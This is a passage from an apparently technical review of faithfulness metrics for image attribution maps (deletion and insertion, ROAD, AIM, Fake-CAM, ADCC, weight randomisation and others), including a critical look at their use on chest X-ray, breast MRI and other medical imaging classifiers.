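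This evidence assumes that the method was reasonably faithful before the noise was added, and detecting noise is easier than deciding between methods such as Grad-CAM and integrated gradients. The fine-tuned copy starts from the original weights but is still a different model. If fine-tuning sometimes hides the chest drain, the copy may learn to use the lung edge and depend on the drain less than the classifier the hospital runs. The cap is a problem for large findings, because at $\beta = 0.1$ the test never fully removes a lesion that covers a third of the film.

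### Leaving patches out of a vision transformer

A convolutional network needs a value at every pixel, so an evaluator who removes pixels must replace them with other values. A vision transformer takes a list of tokens as input, and the evaluator can delete some of them. Each remaining token still encodes its position, so the rest of the image stays in place. Attention masking achieves the same result by preventing the other tokens from attending to the removed ones in any layer.

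*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) calls the distortion that a replacement causes "missingness bias". It found less of this bias in vision transformers than in a ResNet on all three measures, even when it blacked out pixels in both. Dropping tokens instead reduced the bias further. Poolpol and colleagues found a similar pattern in breast MRI, where random removal lowered the class score more slowly with attention masking than with black patches.

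A transformer trained only on complete films may still respond arbitrarily when tokens are dropped, because it has never received a partial film. The evaluator also can't remove anything smaller than a patch, which is 16 by 16 pixels in the ViT-B/16. Dropping tokens doesn't help a hospital that already uses a DenseNet, because evaluating a transformer instead would test a different classifier.

### Changing the score instead of the image

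Blücher and colleagues' symmetric relevance gain subtracts the deletion score from the insertion score. If replacing a given number of pixels lowers the class score by the same amount regardless of which pixels are replaced, both curves fall equally and subtracting one score from the other cancels the distortion. Blücher and colleagues tested only six attribution methods, whereas Picard and colleagues tested twelve and found the score unstable.

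The linear model with four patches shows why subtraction cannot be a general solution. These are its symmetric relevance gains under two replacements, where higher is better:

| Replacement | Ranked by contribution | Ranked by gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.25 | −0.20 |
| One unit darker | −0.14 | 0.24 |

The better map still depends on the replacement, even though a linear model has no distortion to cancel.

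*The Directed Prediction Change* (Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2025) corrects a different fault. In the same example, replacing patch 1 with uniform grey brightens it and raises the class score by 6. The gradient map's value there is positive, so it correctly predicts the rise, but an ordinary removal test counts only a fall as a success. The paper's measure uses the sign of the map's value and the direction of the pixel change to check whether the score moved as the map predicted.

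Iselborn and colleagues tested the directed version on skin-lesion images and loan data. Under the ordinary test, gradients had scored about as low as random maps, even for linear models, where the gradient describes the effect of any small change exactly. Gradients scored better under the directed version, though the improvement was smaller on images than on loan data. The directed version also needed only 40 runs of the classifier on the image data, compared with 640 for infidelity. Iselborn and colleagues recommend using it alongside the ordinary test, which suits maps that compare an image with a reference, such as integrated gradients. The directed version does not address the problem of unfamiliar images.

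### Pixels from an adversarial copy

AIM, short for "adversarial information masking", takes its replacement pixels from an altered copy of the same image. Hsieh and colleagues make the copy with ten small steps, each of which changes the pixels in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, while keeping the total change within a limit $\varepsilon$. They set $\varepsilon$ just high enough that the classifier does no better than guessing on the complete copies. To remove a region, they paste in the same region from the copy:

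$$x' = (1-M)\odot x + M\odot x_{\mathrm{adv}}$$

This leaves no black squares and needs no retraining, but AIM is still biased toward one kind of map. In a linear model, if the limit applies to each pixel separately, the copy shifts every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that lowers the score, so replacing pixel $i$ lowers the score by $\varepsilon|w_i|$. The best possible ranking is then by absolute gradient. In the four-patch example, AIM with $\varepsilon = 1$ is identical to darkening each patch by one unit, where the ranking by contribution did worse than chance.

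The pattern is mixed for real networks, which are not linear. On audio waveforms, absolute gradients did score highest under AIM, while absolute integrated gradients scored highest with both zeros and neighbour filling. On images, a variant of Grad-CAM scored highest under AIM, barely ahead of Grad-CAM itself.

Hsieh and colleagues ran two checks on the replacement methods. The first tested whether random maps get an area of zero between the two removal curves. On images, the area averaged 0.000 for AIM, −0.001 for zeros and 0.022 for neighbour filling. Replacing with zeros did as well as AIM because random rankings average zero under any replacement, so the check provides little evidence about whether black patches distort the comparison between real maps.

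The second check tested whether the two removal orders rank the attribution methods alike. AIM had the highest agreement in 30 of 48 configurations, each a combination of dataset, network and type of feature. Only nine of the 48 involved images, and AIM came first in five of those. The table gives the rank correlations for two of the three image collections.

| Images | Network | AIM | Neighbour filling | Zeros |
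|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 0.49 | **0.76** | −0.62 |
| ImageNet | EfficientNet-B0 | 0.55 | **0.82** | −0.55 |
| ImageNet | RepVGG-B0 | 0.61 | **0.76** | −0.31 |
| Brain MRI | ResNet-50 | **0.54** | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Brain MRI | EfficientNet-B0 | **0.64** | −0.02 | −0.50 |
| Brain MRI | RepVGG-B0 | **0.57** | 0.53 | 0.36 |

The brain MRI results are encouraging for medical use, but they come from a single dataset, and the correlations varied widely depending on how much of the image was replaced.

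### Whether stable rankings are correct

Much of the case for ROAD, symmetric relevance gain and AIM is that their rankings of attribution methods are stable. A score that ignored the classifier and ranked the methods alphabetically would also be stable, with a correlation of 1 across every replacement and both removal orders. Hsieh and colleagues accept that agreement alone doesn't rule out bias, and note that neighbour filling can produce high agreement when the filled images still contain information about the class.

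Disagreement between the two removal orders doesn't prove a fault either. In the pneumothorax example, deletion and insertion gave conflicting scores to a map that missed the drain, and both scores were right. Rong and colleagues make a similar point about their own results. They note that one attribution method may be especially good at finding irrelevant pixels, and they doubt that perfect agreement is desirable.

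A ranking that changes with the random seed is unreliable whatever it measures, because the seed shouldn't matter. Instability across replacement values is less informative, because the replacement value can change what the score measures.

Tests with a known answer, like Zheng and colleagues' noisy maps or the network that Zhang and colleagues built by hand, provide better evidence than stability. Developers can run a small version of the noise test on their own classifier by corrupting a map in steps and checking that its score gets steadily worse. If the score doesn't, the replacement value is unsuitable for that classifier. A value that passes can at least be used to detect a badly damaged map, though it may still rank two undamaged maps in the wrong order.

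## When a good score does not mean a faithful map

The noise test starts from a map that a real attribution method produced and checks whether damaging the map lowers its score. It doesn't cover maps that score well but were made without using the classifier, or maps that an optimiser produced by searching for a high score. Different scores also disagree so often that it can be unclear what a high score measures.

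### A map that marks almost everything

Papers on Grad-CAM and its relatives often use two simpler scores than deletion and insertion. Both multiply the image by the map, $M$, whose values run from 0 to 1, so that highly ranked regions stay visible and the rest goes dark. For one image, they are

$$\text{drop} = 100\cdot\frac{\max\big(0,\ f(x)-f(x\odot M)\big)}{f(x)}, \qquad \text{increase} = \begin{cases}100 & \text{if } f(x\odot M) > f(x)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

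The evaluator averages each over many images. A low average drop and a high average increase are supposed to indicate a good map.

*Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (Poppi, Cornia and colleagues, 2021) showed how easily a useless map can get the best score. For every image and every classifier, its "Fake-CAM" gives every pixel the value 1 except the top left one, which gets 0.

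Suppose a pneumothorax classifier receives two chest X-rays, each masked with a different attribution map. One map keeps the edge of the collapsed lung and darkens the rest, and the other is Fake-CAM.

| | Full film | Lung-edge map | Fake-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class score, film 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.801 |
| Class score, film 2 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.699 |
| Average drop (lower is better) | | 12.5% | 0.07% |
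| Average increase (higher is better) | | 50% | 50% |

Fake-CAM has almost no drop because it removes almost nothing from the image. Average drop measures sufficiency without limiting the size of the region, so marking the whole image gives the best score. Average increase is flawed for a different reason. It counts a rise of 0.001 as much as a rise of 0.07, and changing one corner pixel will raise the score slightly on roughly half of all images.

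Real networks behave the same way. These are Poppi and colleagues' results for VGG-16 on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, in per cent:

| Map | Average drop (lower is better) | Average increase (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-CAM | **0.15** | **45.51** | 32.87 | 35.70 |
| Grad-CAM | 66.42 | 5.92 | 11.12 | 19.56 |
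| Grad-CAM++ | 32.88 | 20.10 | **8.82** | 36.60 |
| Score-CAM | 26.13 | 24.75 | 9.52 | **47.00** |

Poppi and colleagues write that Fake-CAM beat the real methods on both of the simpler scores on all six networks they tested. In their results, however, Score-CAM had a better average increase than Fake-CAM on two of the six, ResNet-101 and ResNeXt-101.

The deletion score clearly shows that Fake-CAM is unfaithful, but the insertion score does not. Fake-CAM gives all pixels but one the same value, so the software restores them in an arbitrary order. Even so, Fake-CAM got a better insertion score than Grad-CAM.

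Score-CAM's low average drop is also weaker evidence of faithfulness than it seems. The method weights each feature map by how much the class score rises when the network receives only the area that the feature map highlights. Average drop measures something close to this, so it favors Score-CAM.

Poppi and colleagues' remedy, ADCC, combines average drop with two other quantities. Complexity is the average value of the map, so a map that marks everything scores 1, the worst value. Coherency is the correlation between the map and a second map computed from the masked image. With all three on a scale from 0 to 1,

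$$\mathrm{ADCC} = 3\left(\frac{1}{\text{coherency}} + \frac{1}{1-\text{complexity}} + \frac{1}{1-\text{drop}}\right)^{-1}$$

Fake-CAM's complexity is almost 1, which makes the middle term enormous and the ADCC almost zero.

A slightly different useless map gets around this. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) set one pixel to 0, another to 1 and all the others to 0.5. The complexity is 0.5, and the coherency is 1 because the map never changes. If halving the brightness of the image lowers the class score by 10%, the ADCC is 3/(1 + 2 + 1.11) = 0.73, close to the 0.76 that Grad-CAM++ scored on ResNet-50 in Poppi and colleagues' experiments. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks, this map's average drop and ADCC were comparable to those of real methods, but its ROAD score was low, as it should be.

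Researchers still use these scores. *JAFAR* (2025) evaluates Grad-CAM maps with scores including average drop, average increase and ADCC. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) acknowledges that Fake-CAM gets nearly perfect results on several scores and calls for better metrics, but its main measures include average increase and ADCC.

### Training a network to produce high-scoring maps

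Fake-CAM exploits scores that few people would defend. Deletion and insertion scores are harder to exploit with a fixed map, but an attribution method can optimise them directly.

Møller and colleagues train a second network to produce maps for a classifier whose weights stay fixed. Each training step works as follows:

1. The second network produces a map for a training image.
2. The software picks a random number $k$, keeps the $k$ highest-ranked pixels and replaces the others with black, blur or noise.
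3. The classifier scores the result.
4. The software adjusts the second network to raise the score of the class that the classifier originally predicted.

Choosing the top $k$ pixels is all-or-nothing, so it has no useful gradient. The researchers therefore add random noise to the map's values before ranking them, and replace the sharp threshold with a smooth one when computing gradients. Training covers the whole insertion curve because $k$ varies.

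Ra-NEM was trained on 10,000 ImageNet photographs and tested on 1,000 others, with each map scored by its insertion score minus its deletion score. It averaged 0.494 over four classifiers. It came first of nine methods on ResNet50, ConvNeXt and a vision transformer, but fifth on VGG16, with 0.395 against 0.532 for RISE. The researchers suggest that Ra-NEM sometimes marks the wrong area because it predicts each map in one pass, without trying out masks on the image. This also makes it fast, taking 0.004 seconds per image compared with about 13 seconds for RISE.

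*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and McMillan, 2025) also optimises the insertion curve directly, but one image at a time. It adjusts five nested masks, which keep from 10% to 90% of the image, over 100 steps each to raise the logit of the predicted class. The attribution map is the average of the five masks.

In Zhang and McMillan's comparison on ImageNet, these optimised maps had the highest insertion scores, 0.729 on VGG16 and 0.849 on ResNet50, compared with 0.487 and 0.566 for the best existing methods. But the maps were broken into scattered fragments, and Zhang and McMillan suspected that the classifier was reaching the same answer in a different way.

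### The same answer by another route

To test this, they looked inside the classifier. For each image, they found the channels (feature maps) in the last block of layers that supported the original prediction. They switched off the channel whose loss lowered the class score most, then the next, and continued until the score had halved. They then recomputed the insertion score with all those channels switched off:

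$$\rho = \frac{\text{insertion score with the supporting channels off}}{\text{ordinary insertion score}}$$

If the restored pixels work through the same channels as the full image, switching those channels off should remove much of the insertion score. A $\rho$ near 1 means the score hardly depends on those channels. The table gives the results for VGG16. The third column, which we calculated by subtraction, is the score that Møller and colleagues use.

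| Map | Insertion | Deletion | Difference | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 | 0.102 | 0.351 | 0.388 |
| RISE | 0.431 | 0.103 | 0.328 | 0.357 |
| Optimised, no constraint | **0.729** | 0.185 | **0.544** | 0.793 |
| Optimised, strict constraint | 0.512 | 0.117 | 0.395 | 0.360 |
| Optimised, looser constraint | 0.566 | 0.081 | 0.485 | 0.423 |

The unconstrained map kept almost 80% of its insertion score, compared with about 36% to 42% for the other methods. Switching off the same number of random channels barely changed any method's score, so the drop for the other methods wasn't simply due to damaging the network.

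An evaluator might have suspected a problem from the unconstrained map's poor deletion score. An evaluator who looked only at insertion minus deletion would have missed it, because the map still ranks first on that combined score by a clear margin.

A second test used an entirely black image. Zhang and McMillan ran the optimiser on it once for each of the 999 classes that ResNet50 did not already predict. With the mask applied, the network predicted the requested class 97.1% of the time. The replacement colour was not black, so the mask could draw a pattern on the black image, and the network recognised the pattern as an object. On a chest film, a mask might similarly create a thin line that the classifier mistakes for the edge of a collapsed lung.

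The constrained versions discourage this by blocking any update during optimisation that would push the classifier's internal activations further from their values on the original image. The strict version produced the requested class from a black image only 0.1% of the time. It also lost most of the unconstrained map's advantage in insertion, which suggests that much of that advantage came from rerouting.

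The evidence is strongest for convolutional networks. On a vision transformer, the black-image test gave the same clear result, but a version of $\rho$ that hides image patches instead of channels did not. On that version, the unconstrained map scored 0.453, slightly lower (better) than two established methods, at 0.467 and 0.462. Zhang and McMillan also note that switching a channel off can put the network in an unnatural state, and that no value of $\rho$ separates faithful maps from unfaithful ones. They tested only blurred and plain-coloured replacements. The more realistic ones described earlier might make rerouting harder.

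### Whether optimising the score is cheating

One could argue that an attribution method should optimise a faithfulness score. Møller and colleagues point out that the best possible insertion curve keeps as much of the class score as possible at every number of visible pixels. If "faithful" is defined by that standard, the map with the best curve is the most faithful, however the software found it. In the four-patch example, gradient times input gets the best possible deletion score when the replacement is zero, and no one would call that cheating.

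This argument is sound as long as the claim stays within the definition. The unconstrained map shows which pixels would make this classifier predict this class when a plain colour replaces the rest. Someone looking for patterns that could trigger a false alarm might want that. A developer who wants to know why the classifier diagnosed a particular patient needs something else, because the classifier may have used different evidence on the full film than on the masked image.

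Grad-CAM's formula doesn't use the insertion curve, so a good insertion score is some evidence that Grad-CAM tracks the classifier's behaviour more generally. When a method is trained to improve its insertion curve, a good score mainly shows that the training worked. Evidence of anything broader has to come from a test that the method wasn't trained on.

In one of their other tests, Møller and colleagues measured how much of an image they had to black out before the prediction changed. For ResNet50, it was 16.8% with Ra-NEM and 24.2% with RISE. This test closely resembles the deletion score and uses one of the replacements from training, so it adds little independent support. They report neither $\rho$ nor the black-image test. Ra-NEM learns from thousands of images and can't tailor a pattern to each one by trial and error, so it may be less prone to rerouting, but this is a guess.

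### Scores that change from image to image

A method's average score can be a poor guide to how it performs on a single image, even when no one has optimised for the score. If one method beats another on 60% of films, an evaluation on 10,000 films will identify the better method with near certainty, but for a single patient's film, choosing that method is only slightly better than choosing at random.

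Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, measured this with statistics from psychological testing. They treated each image as an examiner who ranks the attribution methods, and asked how well the examiners agreed. Krippendorff's alpha compares the observed disagreement $D_o$ with the disagreement $D_e$ expected by chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

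It is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings are random. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable.

Tomsett and colleagues compared gradient maps, gradient times input, a version of SHAP and deep Taylor decomposition (a relative of LRP) on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. They removed up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels in each image, starting with either the most relevant or the least relevant. They also correlated each pixel's value in the map with the drop in the score when they replaced that pixel alone.

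| Test | $\alpha$, mean colour | $\alpha$, random colours |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked pixels first | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Lowest-ranked pixels first | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Single-pixel correlation | 0.04 | 0.09 |

Adding an edge detector to the comparison raised the highest value to 0.48, well short of 0.65. A low alpha may mean that the score is faulty, or that different methods are more faithful on different images. In either case, the average ranking is a poor guide to which map to trust for a given image.

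The edge detector also exposed a weakness in the second removal order, in which the lowest-ranked pixels are removed first. It draws outlines without using the classifier, yet it was among the best methods in this order. It ranks large flat areas lowest, and filling those with the mean colour removes little information. SHAP and gradient times input did well in the usual order but worse than random rankings in this one. Their lowest-ranked pixels count as evidence against the class, so removing them should raise the score. But the network was already more than 99% confident on 59% of the images, so the score could hardly rise. On the 1,600 images with a confidence of 80% or less, both methods beat random rankings.

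Tomsett and colleagues also tested whether the scores rise and fall together across images. The correlation between the drops under the two orders ranged from 0.11 for the edge detector to 0.77 for SHAP. They think this variation suggests that the scores do not measure a single thing. The fact that the correlations are positive is more revealing, if they compare the raw drops, as they seem to. A good map should produce a large drop in the first order and a small one in the second, so if both drops measured map quality, they should be negatively correlated. A positive correlation suggests that some images lose their class score easily whichever pixels are removed, and that the scores partly measure this fragility instead of the quality of the map.

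When a score gives similar results for different attribution methods on the same images, it may depend more on the image than on the map. Tomsett and colleagues count this similarity as a form of reliability. Reliability is necessary for a valid measure but doesn't guarantee validity, as *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) notes in adapting two of their tests.

They stress that they tested only one network on one set of images, and recommend that evaluators repeat the checks on their own data.

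### Larger comparisons

Later studies suggest that the disagreement is not limited to CIFAR-10. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark called LATEC with 17 attribution methods and 20 scores, 11 of them for faithfulness. Its image collections are ImageNet, aerial photographs and retinal scans.

In just 44% of cases, the 11 faithfulness scores agreed on a method's rank more than random ranks would. The figure was 100% for expected gradients, which averages integrated gradients over many reference images, but 56% for Grad-CAM, 33% for integrated gradients and 0% for occlusion. On ResNet50, where 14 of the methods apply, the standard deviation of a method's rank across scores averaged 3.35 places, compared with about 4.0 for random ranks.

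The scores disagreed about as much on retinal scans as on everyday photographs, so evaluators of medical classifiers can't assume that the scores will agree. Some of this disagreement is legitimate, because the scores are based on different definitions of faithfulness and can conflict even when each is exact.

Klein and colleagues recommend using many scores and comparing average ranks, which makes it harder to pick a score that favours one method. Expected gradients ranked highest in their benchmark. But most of these scores remove or alter pixels, and if they share a bias, adding more of them gives that bias more weight in the average. Hooker and colleagues found that averaging over noisy copies of the image could greatly improve a map, but Klein and colleagues saw no substantial gain in faithfulness from this.

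Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*, compared methods on eight datasets and likewise found that different scores seem to measure different properties. Results from one dataset often did not hold on another, so they advise repeating the comparison for each use. They also found that methods with stronger theoretical foundations didn't always outperform methods that need less computation. A hospital therefore can't rely on an ImageNet ranking, or on theory alone, to choose a method.

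### Randomising the weights

One way to avoid these disagreements is to change the classifier so that the right map must change too. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues proposed replacing the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, and recomputing the map. If the map stays the same, Gevaert and colleagues explain, it does not depend on what the network learned, so the method fails the test. An edge detector and Fake-CAM both fail because neither uses the network.

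Passing is much less informative than failing. A map of random noise, generated anew each time, passes perfectly because the two maps are unrelated. An optimised map that fools the classifier would probably pass too, since a pattern that fools one set of weights is unlikely to fool another.

Binder and colleagues similarly argued in 2023 that the test should not be used to rank attribution methods, because noisy maps do well on it. They also argued that randomising from the output downwards leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. The early layers still respond strongly to an object's edges, and strong responses tend to affect the output even through random later layers. A faithful map of the partly randomised network should therefore still resemble the original map. Zhang and McMillan saw this pattern in one of their constrained maps, where the object's overall shape disappeared first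 and its edges lasted until the randomisation reached the early layers.

The results also depend on how researchers summarise them. Møller and colleagues report the rank correlation between the original map and the map for the randomised network, where a value near zero counts as a pass. Grad-CAM++ scored 0.240 on ResNet50 and −0.485 on VGG16, where the negative correlation means that the randomised network's map is partly an inverted copy of the original. Because positive and negative scores cancel, its average across networks was −0.082, which looks like a pass. Averaging the absolute values would avoid this. Gevaert and colleagues report that the outcome for a given method also varies considerably between datasets.

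The test is useful for rejecting a method for a particular classifier if the evaluator randomises the whole network, but passing it is little evidence that the map is right.

### Networks whose workings are known

A stronger check compares the map with a known answer. Domeniconi and colleagues tried to create one by pasting circles, squares and triangles onto crowded cartoon scenes, using the same range of backgrounds for every class. They trained four networks on these images to about 99% accuracy. Since the background does not predict the class, they took the shape's pixels as the correct map. Of the scores they tested, average drop agreed least with this answer. Their own score, which replaces average drop with ROAD in the ADCC formula, agreed most.

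High accuracy doesn't show that a network uses the whole shape. If it recognises a square by its corners, a map that marks only the corners is faithful but gets a lower score. The network could also use the background as a suppressor, for example to correct for brightness.

Zhang and colleagues, who built AttributionLab, demonstrated the first problem by training a network on images with relevant objects both in the centre and at the edge. The network reached 100% accuracy on its training images while using only the objects at the edge. They therefore set the weights of their colour-counting network by hand. That network has 17 layers and about 675,000 weights, and it counts every pixel of a listed colour equally.

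Rankings by deletion and insertion agreed only moderately with the known answer on this network, and less when unfamiliar colours disturbed it. A third test, Sensitivity-N, removes random sets of $N$ pixels and correlates the drop in the network's score with the sum of the map's values for those pixels. It agreed better with the known answer in both cases, with correlations of 0.81 without the disturbance and 0.65 with it. This may be because the known answer was also compared with the map's values, whereas deletion and insertion use only the order of those values.

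These correlations may not hold for trained classifiers. The hand-built network has a true background colour, a dark grey that contributes nothing to its output. Integrated gradients passed Zhang and colleagues' accuracy threshold with this grey as its reference but failed with black, although the two colours look almost the same. A chest X-ray classifier has no such colour, so an evaluator can't look up the right reference. The hand-built network also has no attention layers, so it provides no direct evidence about vision transformers.

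Zhang and colleagues point out that one failure refutes the claim that a method works on any network of a certain type, but one success does not confirm it. A developer could reply that a network that counts colours is too unlike a pneumonia classifier for the failure to matter. The researchers did find similar-looking faults on a trained VGG16. For example, the version of SHAP they tested gave opposite signs to neighbouring pixels of similar colour on both networks. But no one knows the correct map for VGG16, so the resemblance is suggestive at best.

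Training a classifier on images with a planted shortcut is closer to the clinical case, but the researcher has to check that the classifier uses the shortcut.

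## Faithfulness scores on medical images and agreement with clinicians

Most of the comparisons so far used photographs. Their results may not carry over to scans, and medical researchers often don't check whether they do. *One Map Does Not Fit All* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2022) reviewed 102 papers that apply or propose explanation methods for medical images. About a third evaluated the explanations with computed scores alone, and only 5% used both computed scores and physicians' assessments. A review of methods for volumetric scans, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging*, found that most studies evaluate the maps mainly by looking at them.

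### A breast MRI classifier

Poolpol and colleagues ran one of the more careful tests of faithfulness on medical images, using a public collection of 1,022 MRI scans of single breasts. Their classifier uses one transformer to process each slice of a scan and a second to combine the slices. They trained it on 792 scans, kept 114 for validation and computed the faithfulness scores on the other 116.

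They compared seven attribution methods. Last-layer attention and attention rollout ignore the class. The other five use the gradient of the class score: Grad-CAM, its variant HiResCAM, and three methods that weight attention by gradients (Grad-SAM, GMAR and gradient attention rollout). The researchers removed patches in four ways. These are the deletion scores, where lower is better:

| Ranking | Black | White | Darkest value in the scan | Attention masking |
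|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

GMAR scored almost the same as Grad-SAM in this comparison, although another table in the paper lists its attention masking score as 0.445 instead of 0.412.

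Grad-CAM's score hardly changes from column to column, but the random score does, so Grad-CAM beats the random score by 0.008 with black patches and by 0.176 with attention masking. The "black" value was ten standard deviations below the average brightness, outside the range of the test scans, which is consistent with the researchers' suspicion that black patches confuse the classifier wherever they are placed. Every score in the black column is close to a third, which is about the average probability a three-class model gives each class when it has no useful information.

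Poolpol and colleagues' results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that the ranking of methods depends strongly on how patches are removed. Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout lead in all four columns, their scores never differ by more than 0.010, and their confidence intervals always overlap. The removal method matters much more for whether an evaluator can tell a good map from a random one.

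The classifier is weak, with a test accuracy of 0.57. It does best on malignant scans (an AUC of 0.81 against the other two classes), but still misses almost half of them. Poolpol and colleagues point out that a map should be faithful to a weak classifier too, but a hospital can't tell from these results whether the same methods would score highest on a better classifier, which may use more concentrated evidence. They also don't say whether they computed the scores for the predicted class or the true class, which differ for 43% of the test scans.

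### Class-specific and class-agnostic maps

A deletion score tracks the classifier's output for one class as patches are removed. This puts a class-agnostic method, which ranks patches the same way for every class, at a disadvantage even when it correctly identifies the patches that the classifier uses.

Suppose a classifier gives a scan a 0.7 probability of malignancy, and the scan's four patches affect that probability independently. Removing the patch with the spiky edge of a mass lowers the probability by 0.5. Removing the patch with a smooth border, which is evidence for a benign lesion, raises it by 0.2. Removing either of the other two patches lowers it by 0.1.

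| Map | Order of removal | Malignant probability | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the malignant class | Edge, other, other, border | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1, 0, 0.2 | 0.19 |
| Class-agnostic, by size of effect | Edge, border, other, other | 0.7, 0.2, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.34 |

The class-agnostic map correctly ranks the border as more important than the two remaining patches, but it scores worse because the border affects the output in the opposite direction. A fair comparison therefore requires maps of the same kind.

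Poolpol and colleagues made class-agnostic versions of the other gradient methods as well as Grad-CAM, again averaging over the classes with absolute gradients. Grad-CAM fell from joint first to last, but some of the others hardly changed. Grad-SAM's score improved slightly, from 0.412 to 0.403, and GMAR's stayed at about 0.445, so neither seems to have gained much from having the class as an input. Among the class-agnostic maps, Grad-SAM, last-layer attention, gradient attention rollout and attention rollout all scored between 0.403 and 0.413, too close to say which is best. Insertion scores didn't clearly separate the class-agnostic maps either. Even the best, 0.568 for HiResCAM, had a confidence interval that overlapped with that of random rankings, which scored 0.505.

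The conversion both averages over classes and discards signs, so some of Grad-CAM's loss may come from using absolute gradients rather than from averaging over classes. Poolpol and colleagues don't claim that their conversion is the best one, and Grad-CAM might do better with a different one.

The right kind of map depends on the question. A radiologist who wants to know why the classifier chose malignant over benign needs a class-specific map, but a class-agnostic map may be enough for a developer who only wants to know whether a corner marker affects the output.

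### Other medical benchmarks

Barekatain and Glocker (2025), in *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging*, compared Grad-CAM with gradient attention rollout on four transformers. They used 520 images of blood cells and 117 breast ultrasound images. They write that Grad-CAM did better on every architecture, but their deletion scores don't bear this out:

| Deletion score (lower is better) | ViT | DeiT | DINO | Swin |
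|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells, Grad-CAM | 0.60 | **0.38** | **0.27** | 0.82 |
| Blood cells, gradient attention rollout | **0.42** | 0.52 | 0.36 | **0.60** |
| Ultrasound, Grad-CAM | 0.63 | **0.61** | **0.51** | 0.65 |
| Ultrasound, gradient attention rollout | **0.61** | 0.63 | 0.60 | **0.56** |

In both datasets, Grad-CAM scores better on two of the four networks and worse on the other two. Its insertion results are stronger, with better scores in six of the eight comparisons and a tie in one.

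Barekatain and Glocker also conclude that DINO, a transformer pre-trained without labels, is the easiest of the four to explain, and suggest weighing this against accuracy when choosing a model. That is risky because they report no random-map control, so DINO's low deletion scores could mean that it loses confidence easily whatever the evaluator removes. On the ultrasound images, DINO's accuracy was 81%, against 90% for Swin, which is a large loss to accept for a difference in scores that may have nothing to do with the maps. Poolpol and colleagues say this study also found Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout to be the strongest class-specific methods, but it tested only those two.

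Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues published a larger benchmark, *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, at a computer vision workshop in 2026. They compared 11 methods on ImageNet and on ten medical collections from MedMNIST, whose tiny images they enlarged. They ranked the methods on six scores and averaged the ranks. Over all the collections, SmoothGrad came first on a ResNet-50 but second to last on a vision transformer, where Grad-CAM came first. Occlusion came first on CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. Grad-CAM's average rank on the ResNet-50 was 2.67 for ImageNet and 7.78 for CT images.

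The dependence on architecture is believable, but the exact ranks deserve little weight. Two of the six scores are meant to measure localisation but use no expert markings. They restore the highest-ranked regions to a blurred image, so they are closer to insertion scores. One should measure the classifier's confidence and the other whether its answer is correct. But the supplementary tables of *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* list identical values for both, so the average counts the same result twice. For two of the medical collections, the ResNet-50 put nearly every test image in one class. The supplement also gives Grad-CAM an average rank of 4.50 on ImageNet with the ResNet-50, not 2.67.

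Kowsar and colleagues found that infidelity barely differed between methods, while robustness to small changes in the image differed greatly. They conclude that robustness cannot stand in for faithfulness. This is right, since a constant map is perfectly robust without being faithful, but their evidence for it is weak. They rescaled every map to run from 0 to 1 before scoring it. Infidelity depends on the size and sign of a map's values, and rescaling destroys both, which may be why the methods' infidelity scores were so similar.

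*Establishing the robustness metric as a scalable proxy for clinical relevance* (2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It tested seven scores on eight attribution methods for brain MRI, and compared the scores with known patterns in brain anatomy and with radiologists' assessments. Many common scores had a negligible correlation with this clinical evidence, and only a robustness score consistently correlated well with it.

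The two studies are compatible because they define robustness differently and compare it with different things. The robustness score in the brain MRI study measures whether maps stay the same when developers retrain the network from a different random start. If two such networks learn to use different features, a faithful method should produce different maps, so it would score worse. An edge detector, which ignores the network, would score perfectly. The score may still suit researchers studying the disease, but a developer can't use it to learn what one particular network does.

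### When the map covers the lesion

Many medical studies measure localisation instead of faithfulness. A radiologist outlines a nodule, and if the attribution map highlights the outlined area, the researchers conclude that the classifier uses the nodule.

That conclusion needs two further premises. The map has to be faithful, and the classifier has to be responding to the nodule rather than to something else in the same place. In images of a collapsed lung, for example, a chest drain may lie beside the lung's edge. The argument usually fails on the first premise, because the overlap was supposed to be the evidence that the map is faithful. Researchers can use overlap to learn about the classifier if they already know that the map is faithful, or about the map if they already know what the classifier uses, but they usually know neither.

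An attribution map's overlap with a lesion can reveal little about its faithfulness. In Poolpol and colleagues' example of a malignant scan, all the class-specific methods highlighted the lesion, but their deletion scores over the test set ranged from 0.336 to 0.447.

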